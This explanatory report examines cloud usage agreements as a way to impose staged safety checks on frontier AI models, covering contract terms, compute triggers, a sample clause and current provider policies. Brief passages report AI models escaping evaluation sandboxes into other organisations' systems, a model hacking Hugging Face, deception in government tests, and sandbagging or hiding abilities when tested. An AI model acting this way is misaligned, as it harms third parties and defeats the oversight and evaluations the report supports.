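# Cloud provider usage agreements that require staged safety checks on AI models

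## What cloud providers sell to AI developers and what their contracts govern

Building an advanced AI model takes a very large amount of computing power, or compute, and most companies that do it rent at least part of what they need. The compute providers they rent from are chiefly the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, along with newer specialists such as CoreWeave, an American firm that rents out AI chips. Every rental comes with a usage agreement, the set of contract documents that governs what the customer may do with the service. A staged safety condition would be a new term in that agreement, making continued or larger access depend on safety checks at set points in a model's life, such as before a training run passes a certain size or before the developer releases the model. A provider might adopt the term voluntarily or because a law requires it. Either way, the effect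 would depend on who runs the machines, what the provider can see of the work on them, and which documents the parties signed.

### Why developers need so many chips

A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights by running text or other data through the model, measuring how far its predictions miss, adjusting every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeating this an enormous number of times. Each calculation is only a multiplication or an addition, so developers spread the work over thousands of AI accelerators, which are chips that do many simple calculations at once. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU). The chips have to exchange results constantly, so they sit close together on a very fast network.

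Microsoft's May 2023 policy paper, *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, describes one such machine, which the company built near Des Moines, Iowa, for the sole use of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. It opened in 2020 with more than 10,000 GPUs and 285,000 CPU cores. Deals have since grown much larger. In May 2026, the AI developer Anthropic took over all the compute at a SpaceX site in Memphis, more than 220,000 GPUs, according to sensemaker's *Anthropic's compute week*.

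Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower body of data or feedback to give a trained model a particular skill or manner. It usually takes far less compute than the original training run. But a frontier model is too big to fit in one chip's memory, and adjusting its weights takes additional memory, so fine-tuning all of them still requires a cluster of machines.

Deployment means running the finished model to answer requests. A single answer costs little, but a popular service receives many requests at once, so the developer has to keep many copies of the model running, each typically spread over several chips. The copies do not need to exchange data, and Microsoft noted that deployment can do without the highly specialised infrastructure that training requires. Deployment is therefore easier than training to spread across sites and countries.

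In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development, compared with $2.4 billion for serving customers, according to Kahn (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. If other developers spend in a similar ratio, a safety condition that applied only at release would take effect after the developer had used most of the compute.

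### Four arrangements, from landlord to developer

The provider least involved in AI is a landlord that supplies a building, power and cooling, while the tenant runs chips that it owns or leases from someone else. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a survey of Anthropic's commitments by capefearadvisors, lists a twenty-year lease of roughly 401 megawatts of capacity at a TeraWulf campus in Kentucky and, separately, a financing vehicle that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. A landlord can measure electricity use and control physical access, but it would not ordinarily have a customer account to suspend or a record of the jobs on the machines.

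Anthropic is moving partly in this direction. According to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), partners in its Anthropic Direct programme find the land and power and manage the data centres, while Anthropic leases the compute, with rent of $125.2 billion over five years. This arrangement falls somewhere between leasing space and renting machines. How much a partner could observe would depend on who administers the hardware day to day.

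Infrastructure rental matters most to the proposal because frontier developers do much of their training this way. The provider owns and maintains the machines, and the customer installs and runs its own software. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), the provider is usually responsible for the premises, the hardware's built-in software, the network, and keeping customers' work separate, while the customer manages its own data and decides which of its staff may log in. The provider therefore has billing information, basic technical data on how the customer uses the hardware, and the power to grant or revoke access, but it does not normally see the customer's code or data.

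A "bare metal" service gives the customer whole physical machines without the provider's usual layer of software in between. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI is labeled "bare metal." CoreWeave (2025) put the total value of its OpenAI contracts at up to about $22.4 billion and said the latest would power the training of OpenAI's next generation of models. A multiyear deal with Anthropic followed in April 2026, which according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Will Use CoreWeave's AI Capacity to Power Claude* (2026) was for both building and deploying Claude models.

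In a managed model service, the provider runs the model itself and customers send it requests over the internet. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models this way and adds its own safety systems. The provider has one relationship with the developer whose model it offers and another with the businesses that use the model. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* covered the second, allowing customers to use Claude on Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI only in compliance with the cloud provider's own policies. Since the provider operates the software, the natural point for it to require a check is before it adds a model to its catalogue, though the model already exists by then. Heim and colleagues exclude managed services from their definition of a compute provider, but add that the same powers could help if governments wanted to regulate such services.

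Some providers also train their own models on their own machines. This work has no outside customer, so there is no usage agreement in which to put a condition. Heim and colleagues want any oversight scheme to cover this use too, so that a company cannot escape the rules by classing its work as internal. Because a contract term cannot cover internal use, this would take a law or a company policy that copied the term.

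In practice, developers mix these arrangements. Anthropic has built software that assigns its work to different chips across several cloud providers, partly to reduce its dependence on any one of them. Forlini reports that it also told prospective investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all simultaneously its suppliers, competitors, investors and customers, and that they might put their own computing needs first. A condition in one provider's contract would apply only to the part of a developer's work that runs on that provider's machines.

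### The layers of a usage agreement

An ordinary customer opens an account and accepts the provider's standard terms, which normally span several documents. A general agreement covers payment, liability and termination. Service terms add rules for a particular product. The acceptable use policy, which the other documents refer to, lists forbidden uses. As is typical, the online terms for CoreWeave's ARENA service make the customer solely responsible for all activity under its accounts and forbid it from letting its own users breach the acceptable use policy.

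A frontier developer instead negotiates a master contract with the cloud provider. This contract holds the general terms, with policies attached as exhibits, and a separate order form for each purchase specifies the services. Under the master agreement between CoreWeave and Meta, a Meta affiliate that signs an order form or uses compute on demand accepts the agreement's terms as if it had been an original party.

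CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI defines the acceptable use policy as the one "in the form attached as Exhibit B". Read alone, this definition ties OpenAI to a fixed text rather than to any version CoreWeave later posts on its website, although contracts of this kind often have other clauses that allow updates. Where the documents conflict, the negotiated text commonly takes priority.

Some large customers have also negotiated a say in changes, rather than accepting standard terms as offered. Law Insider's *Common use of Service Features Clause in Contracts* reproduces a clause from two CoreWeave master agreements. If the clause requires the customer's consent and the customer withholds it, the parties must meet within ten days and agree on a reasonable alternative. Meanwhile, CoreWeave must still deliver what the order form specifies. The clause covers features and technical specifications,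 so it may not govern a safety rule.

A provider that added a staged safety condition to its public acceptable use policy would mostly bind customers who could never afford to train a frontier model. To bind the few who can, it would probably have to write the condition into the master contract or the order forms and get the developer to agree at signing or renewal.

Payment terms complicate this further, because many large deals are "take-or-pay", meaning the customer owes the money whether or not it uses the machines. Kahn reports that, as of October 2026, Anthropic had committed at least $475 billion to future cloud purchases, much of it owed regardless of use. An amended filing soon afterwards put the company's compute commitments of all kinds at $895.4 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). If a provider withheld service until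 a safety check was finished, somebody would have to pay for the idle chips, and a workable condition would need to specify who.

Termination rights also vary. SpaceX's agreement to supply Anthropic at $1.25 billion a month runs until May 2029, but either side can cancel on ninety days' notice, capefearadvisors reports. A provider with that right can drop a customer whose conduct worries it, even without a safety clause. But it has no way to pause service at a defined point and resume once the developer has met a defined condition.

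### Where the proposal came from

The idea developed over about ten months. Microsoft's 2023 blueprint proposed requiring developers of a small class of "highly capable" models to obtain a government licence. The company envisaged that the licence would require advance notice of large training runs, risk assessments, extensive testing before release by internal and outside experts, and "multiple checkpoints along the way". The requirement would at first apply to models trained with more than a set amount of compute, until regulators could work out a threshold based on what models can do.

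Microsoft, itself a leading provider of AI data centres, also proposed licensing their operators to make the regime enforceable. It borrowed the know-your-customer check from banking, where institutions must verify their clients' identities and watch for suspicious transactions. Operators could help a regulator confirm that developers held the right licences, and might report any use of compute that looked like a large training run. The proposal included staged checks from the beginning, but as part of a public licence rather than a private contract.

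That October, Janet Egan of the Harvard Kennedy School and Lennart Heim of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, developed the banking analogy in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). They proposed that the US government require providers to identify any customer whose use would cross a threshold of total calculations. Providers bill by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into total calculations without looking at the customer's code. Egan and Heim suggested setting the initial threshold at about the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, whose training had cost an estimated $50 million. Customers would go through the identity check before reaching the threshold.

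Two other points in their paper are relevant to staged conditions. First, the provider can restrict or shut off rented compute at any stage, unlike a chip that has left the country. Second, the provider could check more than a customer's identity. If the government made the leading AI companies' voluntary safety commitments mandatory, providers could confirm that a customer was complying before giving it access to compute.

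Heim, Egan and six co-authors widened the scheme in March 2024. They gave compute providers four roles:

- **Securing:** protecting models, data and facilities against theft and attack.
- **Record keeping:** holding information on who the customers are and how much compute they use.
- **Verifying:** actively checking customers' identities and whether their activities match what they have reported.
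- **Enforcing:** restricting or cutting off the compute of customers who break the rules.

They wanted to keep verifying and enforcing separate, since a provider might act on a tip from the police, or might find a breach and leave the response to a regulator. In a mild form of enforcement, a provider could slow a customer's access or limit certain workloads until an approval came through, much as a bank holds a transaction for review. It could also refuse to provide the compute for a very large training run until the developer proved that it had notified the government. This would effectively be a staged condition, but the provider would check paperwork instead of requiring a safety evaluation, which tests whether the model has dangerous abilities or whether its safeguards hold.

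Heim and colleagues cover the contractual version in three sentences of the same discussion. They observe that providers already enforce their own terms of service, and could enforce safety rules without waiting for a government by adding stipulations on AI development and use. They offer a conceptual model and say it is not a blueprint ready for implementation.

### The argument in six premises

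Together, these points form an argument for staged safety conditions with six premises. The argument needs all six, because a condition that fails any one of them either does not bind the developer or should not bind it.

1. Frontier developers depend on rented compute. They cannot train or deploy their most capable models without machines that another company controls.
2. The provider can tell when a check is due. It can detect the trigger, meaning the measurable event that sets off the check, such as a total of compute used or a planned release.
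3. The provider can tell whether the developer did the check, on the right model, and with what result.
4. The provider is able and willing to refuse service. Its contract and its systems allow it to, and it will accept the cost, or else a law compels it.
5. A refused developer has no equally good alternative, whether from a rival provider, a data centre of its own or a supplier abroad.
6. The provider is a proper party to decide whether a developer may go on.

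## What a staged safety condition would contain

A staged safety condition has five parts. If a contract leaves one out, the parties will have to agree on it later, probably during a training run.

- The stage is the period of the model's life that the condition covers, such as training or release.
- The trigger is the measurable event that makes a check due. "Before release" is only a stage. "Fourteen days before anyone outside the company can use the model" is a trigger, because both sides can put a date on it.
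- The check is what the developer has to do. Usually this is a safety evaluation, but it could also be a security review or a notice to a government.
- The evidence is what the provider receives to show that the check took place and how it came out.
- The consequence is what happens to the service if the evidence is missing or the result is bad. The provider might refuse to add machines, hold the customer at its current level or suspend the job.

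Construction lenders use much the same structure. The bank pays out the loan in instalments, and before each one an inspector certifies that the builder has finished the last piece of work. The comparison is weakest for the check itself, because nobody has a way to tell whether a model is safe that is as reliable as looking to see whether a house has a roof.

The parties also have to decide whether the developer must only run the tests or must get a particular result. If running them is enough, a developer can satisfy the condition by reporting that its model is dangerously good at designing pathogens. If the result matters, someone has to set a limit beforehand. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes an alternative to a simple pass or fail. The developer sets pairs of thresholds, one for risk and one for how well its safeguards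 work. When the model reaches the risk threshold, the safeguards must reach theirs, and if they cannot, the developer pauses. A contract could copy this by requiring better safeguards after a worrying result before resorting to a shutdown.

### Conditions, promises and prohibitions

Lawyers distinguish a condition precedent, which must be met before a duty arises, from an ordinary promise. If supplying safety evidence is a condition precedent, the provider owes the developer no further compute until the evidence arrives. If the developer sends nothing, the additional machines stay off without any action by the provider.

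Under a promise, the developer agrees to run the tests, and the provider keeps supplying compute in the meantime. If the developer breaks the promise, the provider may be able to terminate the contract. But someone at the provider must first notice the breach, and contracts commonly require written notice and a period for the developer to fix it. A thirty-day period would cover a third of a ninety-day training run. The provider then has to decide whether it is willing to lose a very large customer.

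Acceptable use policies usually consist of prohibitions, such as a ban on using the service to develop weapons. These prohibitions set no date on which the customer must show compliance, so the provider has to discover violations itself or hear of them from someone else.

Conditions, promises and prohibitions differ mainly in who loses when safety tests don't happen. Suppose an honest developer's testers are three weeks late. Under a condition, thousands of expensive chips sit idle until the tests are done. Under a promise, quite possibly nobody notices the delay, and under a prohibition the delay breaks no rule. Developers therefore have good reason to resist conditions even if they fully intend to do the tests.

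The provider can waive a condition, so conditions are not automatic in practice either. A provider that does not enforce the first deadline may find it harder to enforce the second, unless the contract states that waiving one deadline does not waive later ones.

### What a check could find at each stage

Before a large training run there is no model to test, so the provider can ask for a plan that states who is responsible for safety, how the developer will protect the weights from theft, which tests it will run and what result would make it stop. The developer can also train smaller models first and extrapolate from them. A check at this stage would catch a developer that had no plan, but not an ability that nobody had predicted. Stelling and colleagues want developers to specify safeguards in advance because capabilities can improve rapidly and unpredictably. Refusal also costs the developer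 least at this stage, since it has not yet spent anything on the run.

During the run, the training software saves copies of the model at intervals in case a machine fails. Testers can work on a saved copy without interrupting training. They might find, for example, that the half-trained model is already better than its predecessor at spotting software flaws. But a half-trained model is a poor guide to the finished one. It has not yet had the training that teaches it to follow instructions and use tools, so it may fail tasks that the finished model could do. Testers can partly correct for this by briefly fine-tuning the copy before they test it, which takes more time and compute.

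Developers often use a new model for their own coding and research before releasing it to customers. A check before this internal use would examine whether the model tries to get around restrictions, what it could reach on the company's network, and how easily an outsider could steal it. The check would tend to miss behaviour that appears only after the model has worked for weeks with real permissions.

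Events in 2026 made a check this early look more important. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) mentions four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed testing incidents. A condition tied only to release would not address harm during testing. The incidents also show that a check can itself do damage, so the contract should specify how testers must isolate the model.

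A check before release is probably the most informative. By then the model is finished, and the developer has added the filters and monitoring that customers will encounter. Testers can try to misuse it and count how often the safeguards fail, but they cannot try everything the public will try or test the model with tools that do not exist yet. If the developer plans to publish the weights, this is also the last check that can prevent anything, because nobody can recall a downloaded copy.

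The evidence for a check after release comes from real use. A serious incident, a substantial update or the passing of six months could trigger the check. If the developer serves the model from rented machines, the provider can still withhold capacity. However, the check finds some problems only after they have hurt someone. By then businesses may also depend on the service, and cutting it off could hurt people too.

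### A worked example

For a check during training, the natural trigger is the amount of compute used. The formula is:

compute used = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other.

Take a run on 40,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, at 34% utilisation for 90 days. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so:

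40,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.34 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.06 × 10²⁶ operations

The run uses about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations a day. Three checks, each at double the compute of the last, would fall as follows:

| Compute used (operations) | Reached on about day | Share of the run completed | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 21 | 24% | 20.4 million |
| 5 × 10²⁵ | 43 | 47% | 40.8 million |
| 10²⁶ | 85 | 95% | 81.7 million |

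The provider knows the number of chips and the hours. The manufacturer's data sheet gives the peak speed, but this depends on the number format, so the parties have to agree which format to use. Utilisation is the least certain input. At 25%, the same run would end at about 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations without reaching the third check, while at 45% it would reach it on day 64. The parties can avoid disputes over utilisation by fixing an assumed value in the contract and stating the trigger in chip-hours, which the provider already counts for billing.

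The checks come earlier if the run uses more chips. With 60,000 chips and the other inputs unchanged, the run would pass 10²⁶ on day 57 and finish at about 1.6 × 10²⁶.

A clause for the original example might read as follows. It is the author's own illustration and comes from no actual contract.

> (1) The Customer will notify the Provider within one day each time a training run reaches 20.4 million, 40.8 million and 81.7 million chip-hours. (2) At each point the Customer will save a copy of the model, and an evaluator approved by both parties will test that copy for the abilities listed in Schedule A. (3) The Provider will continue to supply compute for seven days after the first and second points, but there is no such period after the third. It has no duty to supply more for the run until it receives the evaluator's signed report, which must identify the copy and give the results. (4) If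 a result exceeds a limit in Schedule A, the Provider's duty resumes only when the evaluator confirms that the Customer has implemented the matching safeguards in Schedule B. (5) The Provider will restore service within one day of receiving the required report or confirmation. The Customer will pay for idle machines for the first fourteen days of any suspension, after which the parties will share the cost equally. (6) Nothing in this clause entitles the Provider to inspect the Customer's code, data or weights.

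The seven-day window lets testing continue alongside training. It does not work at the third check, on day 85, because the run ends on day 90, before the window closes. Even without the window, the third check comes very late. The model is 95% trained by then, so if the provider withheld compute, the developer could keep the latest saved copy and finish training elsewhere with a modest number of chips. The third check might do more good if it determined access to the machines for running the finished model instead.

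Paragraph 5 matters because delay is expensive. The 40,000 chips provide 960,000 chip-hours a day, so at an assumed $2.50 per chip-hour, each idle day costs $2.4 million. A developer would therefore want a firm limit on how long the evaluator could take.

The clause also doesn't define "training run", but a real contract would have to. The parties would need to decide whether to count failed attempts, compute used to generate training data with another model, and the later training that turns a raw model into a product. Otherwise, a developer could stay under a threshold by counting one run as two.

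### Who vouches for the result

The simplest evidence is a signed statement from the developer. It is quick to produce and discloses few secrets. The people signing it know the model better than anyone else, but they also have the most to lose from a bad result. Even if the provider cannot verify the statement, it has some value because a knowingly false one would be a clear breach of contract and perhaps fraud, which gives the developer's lawyers and executives a reason to ask questions before they sign.

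An independent auditor has less reason than the developer to skew the result, though the developer usually chooses and pays the auditor. The report's value depends on how much access the auditor has. An auditor who reads the developer's test records can confirm that the developer followed its procedures, but would have to run tests on the model to find out whether the developer's tests were any good.

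Government testers do not depend on fees from the developer, and they may know things about weapons or cyberattacks that they cannot share with a private company. But they have limited staff and are subject to political control. A provider might also receive only a yes or no, since the details could be classified.

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) compare the same three verifiers in a related field: the exporting company, an accredited outside auditor, and the US government bureau that enforces export controls. They rate the effectiveness of export document checks as low and that of physical inspections as high, but inspections are intrusive and costly. Because the bureau has a small budget and outdated technology, they favour methods in which private firms do much of the work. No system for accrediting the auditors exists yet.

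In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors alleged that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro had conspired to smuggle chips to China. According to the charges, inspectors were shown non-working replica servers with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, and one defendant impersonated an assistant from a local law firm. The AI equivalent would be to give the evaluator a less dangerous model than the one in training. This should be easier to do, because a model has no visible serial number, and a signed report proves little unless something ties it to the right copy of the model. Technical methods could provide that link.

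### What developers have already agreed to

Twelve AI companies published safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul. These policies describe how each company will identify, measure and reduce catastrophic risks. A provider could write a one-line condition requiring each developer to follow its own framework.

The study by Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI suggests that this would achieve little. They scored the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that matched the highest score on each criterion would still get only 54% overall, and 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, the part closest to a safety check.

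These figures measure written commitments in 2025, not what the companies do, and the scoring involved judgement. A company with a vague framework could still test carefully, but vague wording is hard to enforce in a contract. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about major steps like pausing development, and a provider could hardly prove that a customer had broken a commitment to consider something. All twelve companies also scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. The developer can also revise its framework, and Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification.

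Two bodies of law already refer to the frameworks. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer of a general-purpose model that poses systemic risk can show compliance by signing a code of practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, which must cover internal use as well as release. A developer that violates its own framework can face a fine of up to $1 million per violation, but Stelling and colleagues observe that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

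*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes the approach behind the California law, in which developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies get powers to verify it. The report supports this approach but concludes that California needs to strengthen its evaluation system. A cloud contract that relied on outside evaluators would face the same weakness in evaluation.

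The US federal government has preferred voluntary arrangements. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on testing models for their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* says the order required agencies to develop a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before its release to trusted partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* says the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered.

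The White House finished the framework at the start of August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*) but did not disclose the text, the test metrics or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that it was still unpublished on 10 September. Because the threshold is secret, a provider could not copy the government's trigger into a contract. It could instead require the developer to show that it had asked the government whether its model was covered and, if it was, had offered access.

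The government's thirty-day timetable also suits a finished model better than one still in training. In the worked example, a thirty-day test that began at the first threshold would end on about day 51, eight days after the run reached the second.

The framework may be less voluntary than it sounds. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, quotes Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, who regards it as a "soft compliance" system that companies cannot really refuse once the White House sees a security risk. In June the Commerce Department had already used an export control directive to make Anthropic take two of its top models offline, and OpenAI had limited the first release of a model at the government's request. Developers can therefore face consequences, but they cannot read in advance what would trigger them.

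On 29 September, the White House and six companies followed with a broader accord on what Trump calls "super intelligence". Mascellino describes four layers that the companies agreed to have: internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) names the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Of the three largest cloud companies, only Google signed. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* notes that the parties announced no means of enforcement.

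*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies agreed on in December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors could therefore start work a month before there are agreed standards to audit against, and they have no deadline for finishing.

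Even so, this could help a provider that wanted a staged condition. If every large developer has an auditor on contract, asking for the auditor's report is a much smaller demand than asking a developer to find an auditor. The accord supplies a check and a source of evidence, but a cloud contract would have to add the trigger and the consequence.

A separate body might eventually produce better evidence. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, Rubio-Licht (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry organisation to test advanced models before deployment. The proposal was based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers police themselves. Several bills in Congress would make some tests mandatory.

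### Why a passed evaluation can mislead

It is much harder to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability than to show that it has one. Testers may miss an ability because they asked in the wrong way or gave the model too little time or poor tools, and someone more patient may find it a month later.

A clean test result can offer only limited reassurance. Suppose testers try 1,000 times to get dangerous help from a model and fail every time. If each attempt had a probability p of succeeding, the chance of seeing no successes would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. The clean result is therefore compatible with the safeguards failing about once in every 330 attempts. At that rate, about 3,000 of a million similar attempts by the public would succeed. This calculation generously assumes that the testers' attempts resemble those of real attackers.

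Testers also look mainly for dangers they already have in mind. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. A contract could make this worse by fixing the list of tests at signing. A five-year agreement needs a way to change the list, and the developer will want some protection against a provider that keeps adding to it.

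The model itself may also distort the result. Researchers call it "sandbagging" when a model conceals what it can do, and Stelling and colleagues list this among the features that set AI apart from older high-risk industries. A model might also behave well because it can tell that it is being tested. This worry has become less hypothetical. Shortly before the White House's August meeting with AI companies, Britain's AI Security Institute warned that leading models had shown unprecedented deception and autonomous attacks in its tests, 高 reports. If a model can hide an ability, repeating the same test does not help much, and testers would need other methods, such as further training to draw the ability out.

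Haste is another risk. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had called for faster testing, which went ahead without appropriate security checks, months before one of the company's models hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. A staged condition could add to this pressure, because when each idle day costs millions of dollars, everyone involved wants the evaluator to finish, including the provider if it is sharing the cost.

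Evaluations are still useful because a failed test is strong evidence of a problem, and some models will fail. But a clean report shows only that particular evaluators did not find the problems they looked for in the time they had. The contract should not treat it as proof of safety, and should let the provider reopen the review if a later incident contradicts the report.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a customer downloads a model whose weights are public and fine-tunes it on 1,000 chips for a week. At the same speed and utilisation as before, this takes about 2 × 10²³ operations, less than 1% of the first threshold in the example, so it would not trigger a check even if the customer had trained away the model's safeguards. The contract could also count the original developer's compute, but then every small business that adapted a large public model would need an evaluator. A threshold for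 added compute as a fraction of the original would exempt those businesses, but it would also miss the customer who removed the safeguards, because doing so takes little compute. For this case, an ordinary prohibition, with an investigation when something looks wrong, would probably work better. The federal framework does not cover the case either. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the White House planned to exempt open models.

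A developer might instead train a model in its own data centre and rent machines only to serve it to the public. The provider then has no training run to measure, but it can still impose a condition at release, triggered, for example, by the customer's first request for more than a set number of chips to serve the model. The check would be the same wherever the training took place. Under infrastructure rental, the customer installs the software, so the provider doesn't directly know which model is on the machines. It has to rely on the developer's declaration or on some way of linking the evaluator's report to the running copy. A managed model service mostly avoids this problem because the provider loads the model itself.

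The third developer never releases its model. It uses thousands of copies internally to write code and run experiments, perhaps to build the next model. A check tied to release would never come due, and the chip-hours may look much like those for any other work. The contract could instead require a check a fixed number of days after the training run ends, whatever the developer plans to do with the model. That would at least produce an evaluation. Only the developer can see more specific events, such as the model getting permission to change the company's own security software. The provider could still ask the developer to promise a check before such an event, and have the auditor verify afterwards whether it kept the promise.

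## What cloud contracts require of AI customers today

Cloud providers already withhold some services until a customer fills in a form, accepts extra monitoring or asks for a higher limit. Most of these conditions apply to AI models that the provider offers. The acceptable use policies of Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS), which also cover rented machines, do not require customers to evaluate the models they train. Neither does Google's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, which covers certain models in Google's catalogue.

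Public terms only partly show what frontier developers have agreed to, because those companies negotiate their own contracts. Google's online terms, for example, do not apply to a customer that has signed an offline version. Public terms do show what providers are willing to demand when they set the terms without negotiation.

### General terms: few duties, broad powers

The AWS Acceptable Use Policy dates from July 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its six prohibitions include illegal activity, incitement to violence and attacks on computer systems, and none mentions AI. Microsoft's longer list bars customers from extracting the weights of AI models, but this rule protects the models on Microsoft's services and does not restrict what customers train.

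Both companies forbid customers to mine cryptocurrency, even though mining is legal in most places. This is the closest these general rules come to restricting what a customer may compute, and it applies even to machines whose contents the providers do not normally inspect. The ban is a precedent for a rule about one type of workload, although it prohibits that workload outright instead of requiring customers to pass a check.

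AWS's powers go well beyond enforcing its short list of prohibitions. Under the AWS Customer Agreement of 1 June 2026, it can suspend a customer immediately if it reasonably determines that the customer's use poses a security risk to a third party, could expose someone to liability, or materially breaches the agreement. A training run that was producing a dangerous model might well qualify, but AWS would need grounds for that determination, and the customer has no duty to run the tests that might provide them.

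AWS can also end the agreement for any reason on 30 days' notice. Before it can terminate for an ordinary breach, the customer gets 30 days to fix it. The customer remains liable for the charges AWS bills during a suspension, so the standard terms already make customers pay for idle machines.

The AWS Service Terms of 11 May 2026 also require customers to provide information about their content when AWS reasonably requests it to verify that they are complying with the agreement. AWS promises not to access or use customers' content except to run the service or obey the law. It can therefore ask a developer about a model but ordinarily cannot inspect the model's files. If AWS added a rule on safety evaluations, it could use its existing right to information to request evidence of compliance.

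The contract determines how quickly a provider could add such a rule. AWS can change its online agreement by posting a new version, which takes effect at once. It revises its terms often. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to online contracts, has captured 26 versions of the Service Terms, the latest in October 2026. Microsoft keeps its terms fixed for the length of a subscription, though it may set new terms for new features. Since Microsoft sells five-year reservations for some machines, a customer could go years without having to accept a new safety rule.

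### The duties that come with AI services

Customers take on more duties when they use models that the provider runs. The April 2025 version of Microsoft's Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct requires customers to test every application they build on Microsoft's AI services "thoroughly, continuously". If an application can act with little or no human intervention, the customer must also give people a way to monitor it and step in, and must document its abilities and limitations.

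The AWS Responsible AI Policy of January 2025 is narrower. A customer has to evaluate the risks and do appropriate testing only if it uses AWS's AI services to make consequential decisions, such as medical diagnoses, hiring or lending. It must also tell AWS about its intended uses and its compliance if AWS asks.

Both companies' terms therefore require a check, and a customer that ignores it could lose access. Neither company requires results by a particular date or before a particular event. AWS can request evidence, but until it does, the service continues. The tests also concern the application more than the underlying model. A bank that checked its loan-screening tool for errors would learn very little about whether the model could help someone write malware.

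AWS bars customers from using its AI services to produce training data for other models, unless the service permits it. Microsoft has a similar rule against using outputs to train models that do substantially the same job as its own AI services. These rules appear to protect against copying by competitors. A developer that got its data elsewhere could train a model of any size without breaking either rule.

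| Terms | Date | Training the customer's own models | Duty to test | Monitoring | Suspension and termination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, all services | Customer Agreement, June 2026; Acceptable Use Policy, July 2021 | No rule in either document | None in either document | May investigate suspected violations | Immediate suspension for risk or material breach; termination for any reason on 30 days' notice |
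| AWS, AI services | Service Terms, May 2026; Responsible AI Policy, January 2025 | Limits on using outputs as training data | Testing for consequential decisions | Automated checks of prompts and outputs on Bedrock, its managed model service | Possible suspension from Bedrock |
| Microsoft, all online services | Undated | No rule in the acceptable use policy | None in the acceptable use policy | None in the acceptable use policy | Suspension as far as reasonably necessary, normally with notice |
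| Microsoft, AI services | Code of Conduct, April 2025; other terms undated | Limits on using outputs to train similar models | Continuous testing of every application | Automated checks for violations | Limits on access if Microsoft reasonably believes there is a violation |
| Google, Advanced AI | Addendum, July 2026 | No rule | None | Storage of prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, with automated and human review | Possible suspension or termination for severe, repeated or unresolved abuse |

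### Google's addendum, step by step

The addendum, in its version of 30 July 2026, makes access to some models depend on accepting closer monitoring. It works as follows:

1. Google designates a model or feature as "Advanced AI". Customers get 30 days' notice before it designates something already on general sale.
2. The customer accepts the addendum in the Google Cloud console, once for each project. The person who clicks must have authority to bind the organisation. Without acceptance there is no access, unless Google has agreed otherwise in writing.
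3. Google stores the project's prompts and outputs outside the customer's account for up to 30 days, whatever choices the customer made earlier about its data.
4. Automated tools review this material, and authorised staff can read it where necessary. Google may use it only to check that the customer is using the models safely and within the rules, and then has to delete it.
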